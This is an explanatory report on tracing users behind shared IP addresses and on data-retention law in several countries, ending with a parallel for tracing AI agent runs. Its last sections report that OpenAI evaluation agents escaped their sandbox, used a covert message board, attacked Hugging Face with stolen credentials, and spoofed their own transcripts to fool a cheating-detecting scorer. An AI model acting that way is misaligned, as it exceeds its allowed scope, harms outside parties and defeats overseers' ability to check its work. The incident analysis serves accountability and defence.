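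The bigger limitation is the number of subscribers sharing each address. Donley and colleagues had in mind ratios closer to ten subscribers per address than to a thousand. With a thousand, each would get 64 ports, which is very few for a household with several devices. Giotsas and Fayed report that one address may now represent hundreds or thousands of users. The design with the simplest lookup is therefore practical mostly where few subscribers share an address.

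### Without the server's half

If the server in the RFC 7422 example had logged only the address and the time, the provider would have no port to put into its formula, and up to 14 subscribers would match. A complete log of every connection has the same problem. CircleID's *A Royal Opinion on Carrier Grade NATs* reports that when BT began a trial of CGNAT in 2013, a spokesperson said the company could trace activity to a broadband line from an address, port and time, but not from an address and time alone.

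In *Carrier Grade NAT*, Howard (2014) told fellow network operators that a provider in this position can either hand over the names of every customer using the address at that time, perhaps 10, 50 or 100 people, or reply that the request is too broad to answer. He suggested asking a lawyer which to do.

Some providers record the destination of each connection to make up for the missing port. If only one subscriber behind the address contacted a small forum at 14:03, that record identifies them. This doesn't work for a popular website, which many subscribers may be visiting at once, each through several connections. Ford and colleagues therefore consider destination logging inferior to logging ports at the server.

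Logging destinations is also intrusive, because it gives the provider a list of every site its customers visit, and Perreault and colleagues advise against it unless there is a specific need. The police may not like it either. Howard had heard from officers that it could be awkward to tell a provider which website they were investigating. *ISP CGN logging inc. Destination* (2018), a message to an IETF mailing list, points out that because each connection has its own destination, the provider again needs one entry per connection and loses the savings from port blocks.

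With some CGNAT devices, logs must include destinations to single out one subscriber. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, explains in the CircleID article that a device can let two subscribers use the same public port at once if they are talking to different servers. The device can still tell their replies apart by which server sent them, but the public address, port and time match both subscribers, so only the destination distinguishes them. Huston put the log entry for such a device at 512 bytes and the total at 17 MB per customer per day, which comes to 425 terabytes a day for a provider with 25 million customers.

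### Why servers leave out the port

The IETF recommended port-level logging in *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (RFC 6302; Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011). Durand and colleagues also want timestamps to come from a traceable time source. They prefer UTC to local time because a time-zone note can get lost when a report passes between organisations. Their advice also covers load balancers, which receive connections on behalf of a group of servers.

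Seven years later, O'Reilly investigated why this was still exceptional. He checked the documentation of 16 common server packages. Thirteen could record the port, 11 of them without a verbose mode that bloats the logs and probably slows the server. Only the remote-login program OpenSSH recorded it in any of its default formats, even though O'Reilly counted packages that merely offered such a format. The web servers Apache and nginx could record the port, but an administrator had to know to turn the feature on.

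A port adds about six bytes to a log entry, so storage is not the obstacle. O'Reilly thinks that most administrators don't know the port matters, and he found little guidance explaining why they have to start recording it before they become victims. Those who do know may hesitate because other programs expect the usual log format. Lear points out that the standard Apache log line has no port, and says that changing it takes one setting but may break any tool that reads the file. He was more concerned about small businesses running their own servers than about large companies. O'Reilly suggests writing the port to a separate log, which would leave the old one unchanged.

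Load balancers and similar devices accept the visitor's connection and open a new one to the server, so the server sees the load balancer's port instead of the visitor's. An administrator could follow RFC 6302 on the server and still record a port that no internet provider can use to identify the subscriber. A better log format won't solve this, because the load balancer has to log the original port itself or pass it to the server, which an optional extension to HTTP allows.

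Whether an abuse report includes a port depends largely on who sends it. In *PlayStationNetwork blocking of CGNAT public addresses*, Lockhart (2016), an engineer at an internet provider, wrote that 99.99% of the abuse reports his company received included ports. Practically all of these came from copyright enforcers, whose monitoring tools capture the port automatically. He thought the remaining reports were worth investigating by hand, but almost all of them gave only an address and a time. Police requests were much the same, because they usually started from web logs. These are one engineer's rough figures, but they fit O'Reilly's diagnosis. Copyright enforcers collect addresses to identify subscribers, so they have a strong reason to record the port, whereas web server logs mainly serve other purposes.

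Child-protection work also needs the port number. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* lists IP addresses with port numbers, dates and times among the details in the most useful reports that online platforms send to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

O'Reilly's review, now eight years old, appears to be the latest systematic survey of whether server software can record ports. It did not cover how administrators had configured the software, so the share of servers that record ports today is unknown.

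### Wrong clocks and reused ports

Even a recorded port identifies a subscriber only while that subscriber holds it. In the exchange that Lear quotes, Kerr pointed out that a dial-up session lasted minutes or hours, while a connection under CGNAT may use a port for less than a second. Kerr was replying to Roland Perry, who had written that logging under CGNAT was no different from logging in the dial-up era, when customers took turns with an address. A log accurate to one second, as RFC 6302 recommends, could not separate two such brief connections on the same port in the same second. Huston wanted times in milliseconds for the devices that share a port between destinations.

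How often a port passes from one subscriber to another depends on how many households share the address. If the 33,000 connections per household per day are spread evenly over the day and over 64,512 ports, each port carries about eight connections a day with 16 households behind an address, or one every three hours. With 1,000 households, it carries about 512, or one every 169 seconds. If each connection lasts 45 seconds, a lookup that uses a badly wrong time will return nobody more than 99% of the time in the smaller group, because the port was idle. In the larger group, it will match a connection about 27% of the time (45/169), and that connection will almost always be someone else's. The risk of identifying the wrong subscriber would be higher in the evening, when more people are online.

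Under RFC 6888, an address-sharing device should leave a released port unused for 120 seconds so that stray packets don't reach the next user. With that gap, investigators whose timestamp is off by less than two minutes will find either the right subscriber or nobody. But the rule has exceptions, including one that lets a device reuse TCP ports immediately if it tracks when connections end. Much web traffic uses TCP, so investigators cannot count on the gap.

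Clock errors matter much less with blocks because subscribers keep each block for longer. Tsou and colleagues recommend an extra delay before the device releases a block, partly for this reason. Under deterministic mapping, the time is needed only to choose the right settings and to find which customer had the private address.

| Design | What the provider stores | Chance that a ten-second clock error misses the right entry |
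|---|---|---|
| Log every connection | 5 to 35 MB per subscriber per day | 22%, if a subscriber holds the port for 45 seconds |
| Log blocks of ports | About 34 KB per subscriber per day | 0.07%, if a subscriber holds the block for four hours |
| Deterministic mapping | The settings, plus entries for any overflow blocks | None, unless the settings changed in those ten seconds |

O'Reilly points out that investigators routinely measure how far a server's clock is off and correct for it, so a consistent error does little harm to the evidence. The correction works only if the clock was off by the same amount at the time of the offence, which is harder to establish months later or after someone has reset the clock.

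### Several sightings without a port

The earlier calculation for a culprit who turns up twice extends to any number of sightings, k. As before, the provider reshuffles its subscribers at random before each sighting. It has M of them and puts N behind each address. Each of the M − 1 innocent subscribers joins the culprit's group with probability (N − 1)/(M − 1) at any one sighting, so the expected number who are there at all k sightings is

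(M − 1) × ((N − 1)/(M − 1))^k = (N − 1)^k / (M − 1)^(k−1).

The first row below uses the Belgian limit of 16 subscribers per address. The second is closer to the heavier sharing that Giotsas and Fayed describe.

| N | M | Innocent matches after one sighting | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,000 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 999 | 10 | 0.1 |

When 16 subscribers share each address, two sightings usually leave the culprit as the only candidate. With 1,000 subscribers per address, about ten innocent people also remain after two sightings, and a third is needed before the culprit is likely to be the only one left. The provider only needs to know who was behind each address at each time, which a log of port blocks already shows.

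The formula assumes that the sightings are independent, so that being behind the culprit's address once makes a subscriber no more likely to be there again. Real networks often break this assumption. RFC 6888 requires devices, by default, to keep all of a subscriber's connections on the same public address, because some applications fail if the address changes. If the whole group stays together, a second sighting eliminates nobody, and there are still N − 1 innocent matches however often the culprit returns. The extreme case is deterministic mapping with a fixed group behind each address, where the subscriber is easy to look up if the server has the port, but repeated sightings don't narrow the group if it doesn't.

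Most networks probably fall in between. Let r be the chance that an innocent subscriber who has matched so far will match again at the next sighting. The expected number of innocent matches after k sightings is (N − 1) × r^(k−1). With 1,000 subscribers per address and r = 1/2, it takes 11 sightings to bring that number below one, compared with three under random reshuffling. People's habits also raise r, because subscribers who are online every evening will keep matching a culprit who is active every evening. An investigator who applied the random formula to such a network would be far too confident that the last subscriber left on the list was the culprit.

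### The same fields for an agent

For the retailer with forty agent runs behind one gateway, the fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Behind CGNAT | For an agent | Does the victim see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public address | The shared credential and the gateway's address | Yes |
| Source port | An identifier for the run | Only if the gateway sends one |
| Time | Time of the request | Yes |
| Private address | The operator's internal record of the run | No |
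| Customer record | The employee or account that started the run | No |

The important difference between a source port and a run identifier is that the source port always reaches the other end of a connection, because replies can't be delivered without it. A server with no record of the port received it but failed to log it. A run identifier isn't needed to deliver a request, so the gateway can leave it out, and the supplier then has nothing to log. The gateway's own source port is a poor substitute because a gateway may send requests from many runs over one open connection.

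Giving each run its own credential would work much like assigning each subscriber a port block. The operator would log one entry when it issued the credential, and that entry would cover everything the run did with it. The supplier already logs the access key, so it would have less to change than a web server that has to start logging ports. If all forty runs keep using the same key, only the time and content of each request are left in the supplier's log to tell them apart, and the time matches every run that was active at that moment.

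The storage a log needs is a weak reason for an operator not to keep one. Forty agent runs making 5,000 requests an hour each would produce about 30 MB of log entries an hour, at the 150 bytes per entry that Donley and colleagues measured. By comparison, a provider with a million households would collect about 200 GB an hour.

Outside records will still tend to identify only the operator. A second draft, by O'Reilly (2018), describes the same situation under IPv6, where a provider assigns a large block of addresses to an organisation and records only that assignment. The police can learn which organisation had the address, but the organisation then has to work out from its own records which of its devices used it.

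## What must network operators log by law, and what limits apply?

A law can require an internet provider to hand over the records it has, or to keep records in case someone asks for them. Many countries had only the first kind of law when CGNAT arrived. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to let authorities demand subscriber information that a provider holds. Mounier noted that most EU countries also required providers to identify a subscriber when given a legal order, and that CGNAT left providers unable to comply. Retention mandates are meant to fix this by making providers keep the necessary records about every customer, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

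### Britain adds the port, then the destination

In May 2013 the British government announced plans to deal with "the problem of matching Internet Protocol addresses". Huston, writing for CircleID, doubted that providers would ever voluntarily collect the records needed for this matching. At the volumes he estimated, a very large provider's logs would exceed an exabyte, or a million terabytes, in seven years. He had heard suggestions that in some countries it might be cheaper to pay the fine than to keep the logs.

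The plans became section 21 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015. The section extended an earlier retention law to data, including port numbers, that helps show which IP address or other identifier belongs to the sender or recipient of a communication. It excluded an access provider's records of which websites its customers used, so a lookup could still fail if the website had not recorded the port.

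The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced these rules and removed that exclusion. A minister can now issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to keep specified data for up to 12 months, if an independent Judicial Commissioner approves. The data can include internet connection records, which show the services a customer's device contacted but not the individual pages. One permitted use of these records is to find out who was using a known service at a known time.

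That destination lookup can sometimes make up for a missing port, though rarely for popular websites. Britain responded to incomplete server logs by letting the government require access providers to record more about their customers.

Operators have a duty under this part of the Act only if they have received a notice, which they generally may not reveal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the country's traffic the records cover. Police, intelligence agencies and other listed public bodies can request the data, usually with independent authorisation. The government contributes to the operators' costs.

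### What the EU court allows for IP addresses

From 2006, the EU's Data Retention Directive required telecoms and internet providers to keep each customer's IP address and user ID, with log-in and log-off times, for between six months and two years. It did not mention ports, so even full compliance would not have identified a subscriber behind CGNAT.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive. The court found that general and indiscriminate retention interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), written for the European Parliament. The judgment made no separate allowance for IP addresses. Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the court ruled out national laws requiring general retention of all traffic and location data, even to fight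 serious crime.

The court first treated IP addresses separately in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It accepted that an address can be used to trace a person's browsing, so storing everyone's addresses is a serious interference. But for an offence committed online, the address may be the only lead. The court therefore allowed countries to require general retention of the addresses assigned to the source of a connection, but only to protect national security, combat serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security, and for no longer than strictly necessary.

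Case C-470/21, often called *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024), concerned a French authority that identified people sharing copyrighted files, which is hardly serious crime. The court allowed general retention of IP addresses for fighting crime of any kind, provided that the way they are stored rules out precise conclusions about anyone's private life. The conditions are fairly technical:

- The provider must keep IP addresses, customer identities and other categories of data in genuinely watertight separation, on a secure and reliable system.
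- It may link an address to an identity only through a process that preserves that separation, and a public authority other than the one seeking the data must check the system regularly.
- Retention must last no longer than strictly necessary.
- The authority may use the link only to identify a suspect, not to follow that person's browsing. If the link could still reveal details of someone's private life, a court or independent body must approve it beforehand.

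This reasoning seems to extend to source ports, which don't reveal where a person went online, but it is much harder to apply to destination logs.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is again considering how far its 2024 judgment extends, in a challenge to Belgium's 2022 retention law. The court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises the opinion that Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave on 3 September. Szpunar would allow general retention of all traffic and location data if a watertight separation prevented the data from being used in combination. The Belgian law fails his test because it covers a broad set of data without requiring that separation, and because it lets providers decide some of what they keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. By contrast, the European Data Protection Board, which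 brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has insisted that the 2024 judgment cannot justify retaining data more revealing than IP addresses, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath.

### Germany's port bill

Germany has had no mandatory data retention in force since 2010. The previous government favoured "quick freeze", under which providers preserve data only once there is a suspicion. The current government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), would instead require general storage of IP addresses, and it is unusually specific about ports.

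Whenever an access provider assigns a public IP address to a subscriber, it would have to store:

- the address;
- the associated port numbers, and any other traffic data needed to identify the subscriber;
- an identifier for the line and the assigned user ID;
- the start and end of the assignment, to the second and with the time zone.

It would keep these for three months and then delete them irreversibly. The text follows the 2024 judgment closely. Providers would have to store the data separately from all other customer data, and the Federal Network Agency would check regularly that they do.

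The bill's wording suits providers that assign ports in blocks. At the 34 KB per subscriber per day that Tsou and colleagues' figures imply, three months of logs for a million subscribers would take about 3 terabytes, compared with 450 to 3,150 terabytes for logging every connection. A provider that must log destinations to tell subscribers apart may have a legal problem as well as a storage problem, because the bill forbids providers from using this mandate to store data about the services their customers visit.

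Police could ask who was behind an address if they had an initial suspicion of any offence, and they would not need a judge's approval. Intelligence services could ask too. Providers would pay for storage and receive €15 for a request covering up to three addresses. The Federal Network Agency expects to need 26 more specialist posts.

The cabinet adopted the bill on 22 April 2026. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, responded broadly favourably in *RegE IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). In June the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, welcomed the bill in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Experts disagreed sharply at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). In mid-November the bill was still awaiting a vote, but CCC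 Cologne's *OpenChaos am 03. Dezember* (2026), a hacker club's notice of a talk on the subject, described it as close to adoption.

An EU-wide replacement for the 2006 directive is further off. The European Commission consulted the public from May to September 2025, according to the *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* maintained by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the middle of the year, but it had published neither by July. González Vidal and Mildebrath thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, most governments want EU rules that stay within the court's limits, though some want to reconsider what counts as proportionate.

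### Belgium limits the crowd instead

In Belgium's informal 2012 code of conduct on CGNAT, providers committed to put at most 16 users behind each IPv4 address, to limit their use of CGNAT and to adopt IPv6 as soon as possible. The code does not require logging. The federal police, the telecoms regulator, prosecutors and the economy ministry agreed on it with the providers' association and four large providers.

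Mounier reported that by 2017 most operators in Belgium kept to the limit, and one fixed-line provider had gone down to eight users per address. The mobile addresses that reached the police averaged about four users each, which is below the limit, perhaps because not everyone assigned to an address is online at the same time.

When a server has recorded no port, this measure helps more than any other here. If four users share an address, the police have three innocent people to rule out, compared with 49 in the French case. They still intrude on those three, and the code does not prevent a wrong lookup.

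Putting fewer users behind each address means a provider needs more addresses. A provider with a million subscribers needs 62,500 addresses at 16 users each, but only 1,000 at 1,000 users each. Mounier said that Belgium's biggest providers were moving quickly to IPv6 because they no longer had a financial reason to invest in CGNAT. Belgium then had the highest IPv6 adoption in the world, at 49%, compared with 14% in France. The code may have contributed, but Mounier had no comparison that would separate its effect from other causes. Later that year, Avramopoulos (2017), in *Answer given by Mr Avramopoulos on behalf of the Commission*, noted that the code had been highlighted as good practice at a meeting of network operators.

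### The port that nobody has to record

Germany's bill would require access providers to store port numbers for every customer, but it would not require websites to record them. Police who already know the content of a communication could ask messaging services and other digital services for the suspect's stored IP address, the time and the associated port. A service that never logged the port could not provide it, so the bill would not have helped the German prosecutor in the 2015 chat forum case.

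India comes closer to requiring logs at both ends of a connection. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies to keep logs of all their information and communication systems for 180 days. They must synchronise their clocks with official time servers or sources traceable to them, and give CERT-In the logs when they report an incident or when it orders them to. Cloud and VPN providers must also keep customers' names, contact details and assigned IP addresses for at least five years after the service ends. Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than comply.

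The Indian directions cover web servers but do not list the fields a log must contain. A company could keep its standard Apache log for 180 days and still be unable to supply the source port that an access provider needs, because that log does not record it.

| Rule | Who must log | Fields | How long | Who may ask | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, 2006 (annulled) | Telecoms and internet providers | Address, user ID, log-in times; no port | 6 to 24 months | Authorities chosen by each country | Left to each country |
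| UK Act, 2016 | Operators given a notice | As the notice specifies; may include ports and destinations | Up to 12 months | Police, intelligence agencies, other listed bodies | Operator, with a state contribution |
| Belgian code, 2012 | Nobody; at most 16 users per address | None | Not covered | Not covered | Providers, in extra addresses |
| Indian directions, 2022 | Companies, service providers, data centres, public bodies | Logs of all systems; no port requirement | 180 days; customer records 5 years | CERT-In | The organisation that logs |
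| German bill, 2026 | Internet access providers | Address, ports, line, user ID, times | 3 months | Police, other security authorities, intelligence services | Provider, with €15 per request for up to three addresses |

The EU's planned data retention rules might narrow the gap. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* reports that they could cover hosting, cloud storage, messaging and VPN services. The 15 governments that answered a Council survey in 2025 supported covering online communication services, but the Data Protection Board has warned that obligations on everyone who handles data could amount to mass surveillance. Microsoft has asked for retention to cover only data that providers already hold, which would exempt the servers that do not record ports.

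The Data Protection Board's warning applies less strongly to a narrow rule requiring servers to log port numbers. If a server already logs a visitor's address and the time, adding the port would reveal nothing more about what the visitor did, though it would make the visitor easier to identify. A general duty on every website would still be hard to enforce, particularly against small sites and sites abroad.

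### Suspicion of everyone, or protection for offenders?

Opponents of the German bill object mainly to storage without cause. Digitalcourage (2026), a German privacy group, argues that it places the whole population under suspicion. Piratenpartei Deutschland's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by a party that campaigns on digital rights, makes the same argument and reports specific criticism from the October hearing. Christoph Brill, a lawyer for the German journalists' union, warned that reporters could not be sure how a court would weigh their case, which might discourage investigative work. Niko Härting of the German Bar Association objected that police could use the data even to investigate insults, and said the three-month period was arbitrary.

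Stored data is also a security risk. According to TechRadar, privacy experts argue that safeguards cannot make up for the danger of retaining it. A VPN designed to keep no logs could not obey a logging duty without being redesigned. Germany's separation rule would reduce the damage from a leak, because a stolen port log would identify lines but not the websites visited. But a thief who also had a website's logs of addresses and ports could link visits to particular lines for as far back as the records went. With the provider's customer records as well, the thief could link those visits to people.

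The BDK, the German detectives' association, replies that data protection must not become structural protection for offenders. It notes that the EU court expressly allows IP addresses to be stored for a limited time to identify offenders, and that many EU countries keep them for much longer than three months. The German government adds that an IP address is often the only lead and nearly always the most efficient one.

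The BDK is right that the court has changed its position, and a bill that excludes destinations intrudes far less than the 2006 directive did. But the court also requires the retention period to be strictly necessary, and the weakest part of the government's case is its claim that three months are needed. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) analysed about 66,000 suspected cases of child abuse material and calculated that keeping addresses for 14 days would have linked about 85% of them to a line, and 26 days about 90%. The remaining two months could therefore add at most about 10% of cases. D64 (2026), a digital policy association, cites an earlier BKA paper to argue that the data providers store voluntarily is already enough in just over three quarters of cases. The BKA and the government caution that the results for child abuse material do not directly apply to other offences, some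 of which may come to light later.

Retention time also cannot make up for a missing port. Let R be the share of requests that arrive while the provider still has its records, s the share that involve a shared address, and q the share of those that include the port. If these are independent, and a shared address without a port identifies nobody, the share of requests that single out a subscriber is

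R × (1 − s × (1 − q)).

Suppose s is 45%, as in the countries where Europol found the most investigations involving CGNAT, and no server records the port. With R at 85%, the provider can single out a subscriber in 47% of requests. Storing records longer, so that R rose to 95%, would raise this to 52%. If R stayed at 85% but half the servers recorded ports, it would rise to 66%. The share may well be higher in child abuse cases, since the most useful platform reports include ports.

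None of the figures in this dispute compare identification rates before and after a mandate. Europol and Eurojust, its counterpart for prosecutors, reported in 2025 that providers routinely delete traffic data before requests reach them. This shows that some requests fail for lack of data, but not how many would succeed under a mandate. EDRi and its allies argue that there is too little evidence that retention significantly improves results. Germany is moving from no mandate to a detailed one, which might have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but its government considers a separate evaluation of IP address storage unnecessary and has ruled out an expiry date.

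### Choices for a rule about agents

A legislator who wanted individual agent runs to be traceable would first have to decide who must keep logs. A logging duty on only the retailer in the forty-run example would resemble the German bill. The retailer would know which run held which identifier, but the supplier might have no record to match against it. Extending the duty to the supplier would help only if the gateway sent an identifier that the supplier could record.

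The fields the retailer needs to log depend on whether the runs share an access key. If each run has its own key, the retailer would log one entry per key, containing almost exactly the fields on the German list and nothing about what the run did. If all forty runs share one key, the retailer has to log the time and destination of each request, and the record begins to resemble a British internet connection record. Requiring separate keys would therefore allow a less intrusive logging rule.

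Sharing could also be limited, as in Belgium. If at most four runs shared a key, the retailer would need ten keys, and a supplier that revoked one would stop three innocent runs instead of thirty-nine. For a commercial gateway that serves many companies, a limit on the number of operators behind each address would be more useful.

Privacy matters more for an agent that books someone's medical appointments than for one that checks prices for a retailer. The booking agent's instructions and model calls could reveal far more than an IP address, and a log meant only to identify runs does not need them. The EU court's requirement of watertight separation suggests keeping the register of runs separate from the record of their instructions and the content they read.

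The register's retention period should depend on how long victims take to notice the harm and ask about it, but there is no equivalent of the BKA's analysis for agents. Storage is a minor constraint, since even three months of the forty runs' requests, logged individually around the clock, would take about 65 gigabytes. Quick freeze would need even less storage, but it preserves only data that exists when the order arrives, so it wouldn't help if the gateway kept no log.

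Enforcement would be harder than for internet providers, because operators would be keeping records that might incriminate them. Regular inspections like those planned in Germany might address this for large companies, or an independent gateway could hold the register. Microsoft has suggested that EU retention rules might need to exempt small firms and business-to-business providers. Exempting small agent operators could leave out many of the people a victim most needs to find, since one person can run many agents.

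The supplier would also need a way to request the records. The German bill allows only public authorities to request the stored data, and India's logs go to CERT-In. If an agent overwhelmed a company's service, the company could report the incident under either system, but those rules would not entitle it to see the record that identifies the run.

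## What happened when AI agents attacked outside systems and nobody knew whose they were?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face could not see the operator's records. It shut the agents out on July 13 but did not learn whose they were until July 20, when OpenAI asked it to revoke some stolen credentials.

OpenAI cooperated, and because it had both built the models and run the agents, it held records that would normally be split between a vendor and an operator. Few victims can expect an easier case, but finding the operator still took a week. Separating the individual runs took longer and only partly worked.

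### A trail of other people's accounts

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agent runs, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

The runs also communicated through Artifactory. Earlier in the year, many runs had logged in to it with one shared credential, and agents had started leaving notes there for other agents to find. OpenAI removed that credential from new runs after an outage on July 4. By July 8, the agents had built a new message board that they could write to without logging in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither the shared credential nor access without a login distinguished one run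 from another.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between July 8 and July 13 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also posted stolen credentials for one another, so any run that had read the board could have used a credential that appeared in Hugging Face's logs.

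Most of the evidence Hugging Face could see would have led an investigator first to people who were not running the agents. The agents worked from a hijacked sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and they kept stolen material in an account on another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI (2026) later counted four accounts on four outside services. In the British police cases, an innocent household could come under suspicion because of a typing error, but here the agents were actually using innocent people's accounts.

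Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, described an autonomous agent framework that seemed to be built on a security-research tool. This was a good guess, but the company did not know which model was involved, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one that anyone could run. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the company had told the police about the attack but had not publicly attributed it.

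There had been at least one clue to whose agents they were. METR found that on July 10 Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so traffic from its servers would hardly have stood out.

A wrong guess about the source could have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026) says in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the attack would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. For four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face had no public basis for ruling out a Chinese company's model as the source.

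### Three matches

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 17. It was asking as a customer whether the attack had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under July 16, working from a talk OpenAI gave in August.)

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI's agents were now attacking the company's own research systems. According to OpenAI, this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and at first nobody saw a connection. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, finding the source might have taken much longer.

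On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. It said it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

These matches are not equally strong. The credentials alone made a link possible, as OpenAI puts it, but agents had found many of their Hugging Face tokens in public, where another thief could have found them too. The hostname is much better evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal package service. One way to combine such evidence is to multiply the odds that the two companies were investigating the same incident by a factor for each match:

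new odds = old odds × P(match | same incident) / P(match | different incidents).

Suppose the odds that the incidents were the same stood at 1 to 100 before the call, and that finding two already-replaced credentials was 20 times more likely if they were the same. The odds then rise to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%. If the hostname match was 1,000 times more likely, the odds become 200 to 1, or 99.5%. These inputs are invented, but they show how one specific match can be stronger evidence than two vague ones.

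The third match, the Organization 1 account, should count for less than it seems to. OpenAI had found the credentials in that account's files, so an unrelated thief who came across the account could have produced both matches. Police in Wales had the same problem when a single wiring fault caused six lookups to lead to one innocent home.

Together the three matches identified the operator. None of them identified a run, and tens of thousands of runs remained.

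OpenAI could have found the problem sooner from its own records. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 responders traced a burst of network scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and noticed that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI also found that on May 26 agents in an unrelated workload had used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository there. Better logging would not have solved this, because OpenAI had already recorded the signs and people had seen some of them.

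### Which model, and which run?

The agents in the attack ran on two models. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI distinguishes quite carefully between the individual GPT-5.6 agents. One checked exposed tokens and created a repository on Hugging Face. A second ran code on a production server, a third copied private data into a public dataset, and a fourth took a stolen credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. OpenAI is much less consistent in distinguishing between agents running on the research model, which did most of the damage. It writes that one agent worked out how to run commands on a Hugging Face server but did not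 do so, and that "an agent" ran them soon afterwards, without making clear whether this was the same one. It also reports that agents running on either model executed code on 41 production servers, but does not say which run, or even which model, was responsible for each server.

METR's account fills some of the gaps, because its investigators read the agents' messages and used the names that the agents had given themselves.

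| Action | Who did it, according to OpenAI | Who did it, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Found exposed Hugging Face tokens, July 10 | A research-model agent, which found 14 | 38148c, which found two that worked |
| First read files from a production server, July 11 | A research-model agent | 38148c |
| First ran commands on a production server, July 11 | "An agent" | JAN183411 |
| Opened a draft change to private source code, July 13 | "The agents" | One agent, unnamed |

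To trace a message, METR's investigators looked for the transcript of the run that had produced it. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The investigators tested this method on 100 random messages and concluded that the runs in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because the transcripts had gaps, the investigators could see only a little over 90% of the activity.

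However, these messages were on a board inside OpenAI, while Hugging Face needed to trace actions on its own servers. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked Modal sandbox. It matched them to its own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. In its report, OpenAI does not assign those actions to runs. In the quoted summary, Hugging Face refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular, although METR counted about 700. It was hard to tell from outside how many agents shared an identity, as it is with households that share a CGNAT address.

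The agents' names were useful but also misleading. The main board was started by an agent called PHASEONE10841, which was named after its assigned task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and took almost the same name. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of some joint project. They didn't learn that it was a name until their third visit to OpenAI, by which time they had the full transcripts. A victim who had only the messages could easily have mistaken the two agents for one or missed them altogether.

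Most of the important runs had also ended before anyone looked for them. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access. Finding out what they had done therefore depended on the transcripts OpenAI had kept.

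Matching every action to the run that produced it would not settle how to divide the blame among agents that had worked together. It also would not lead to a person who ordered the attack, because the agents' instructions told them to use only a specified vulnerability in their assigned target. They took on the attack through requests and assignments from other agents, most of which were trying to work out how an automated scorer would judge their answers.

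### Logs that the agents could alter

Some of OpenAI's agents could change what their own transcripts recorded, whereas an internet provider's customers cannot normally edit its translation table. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

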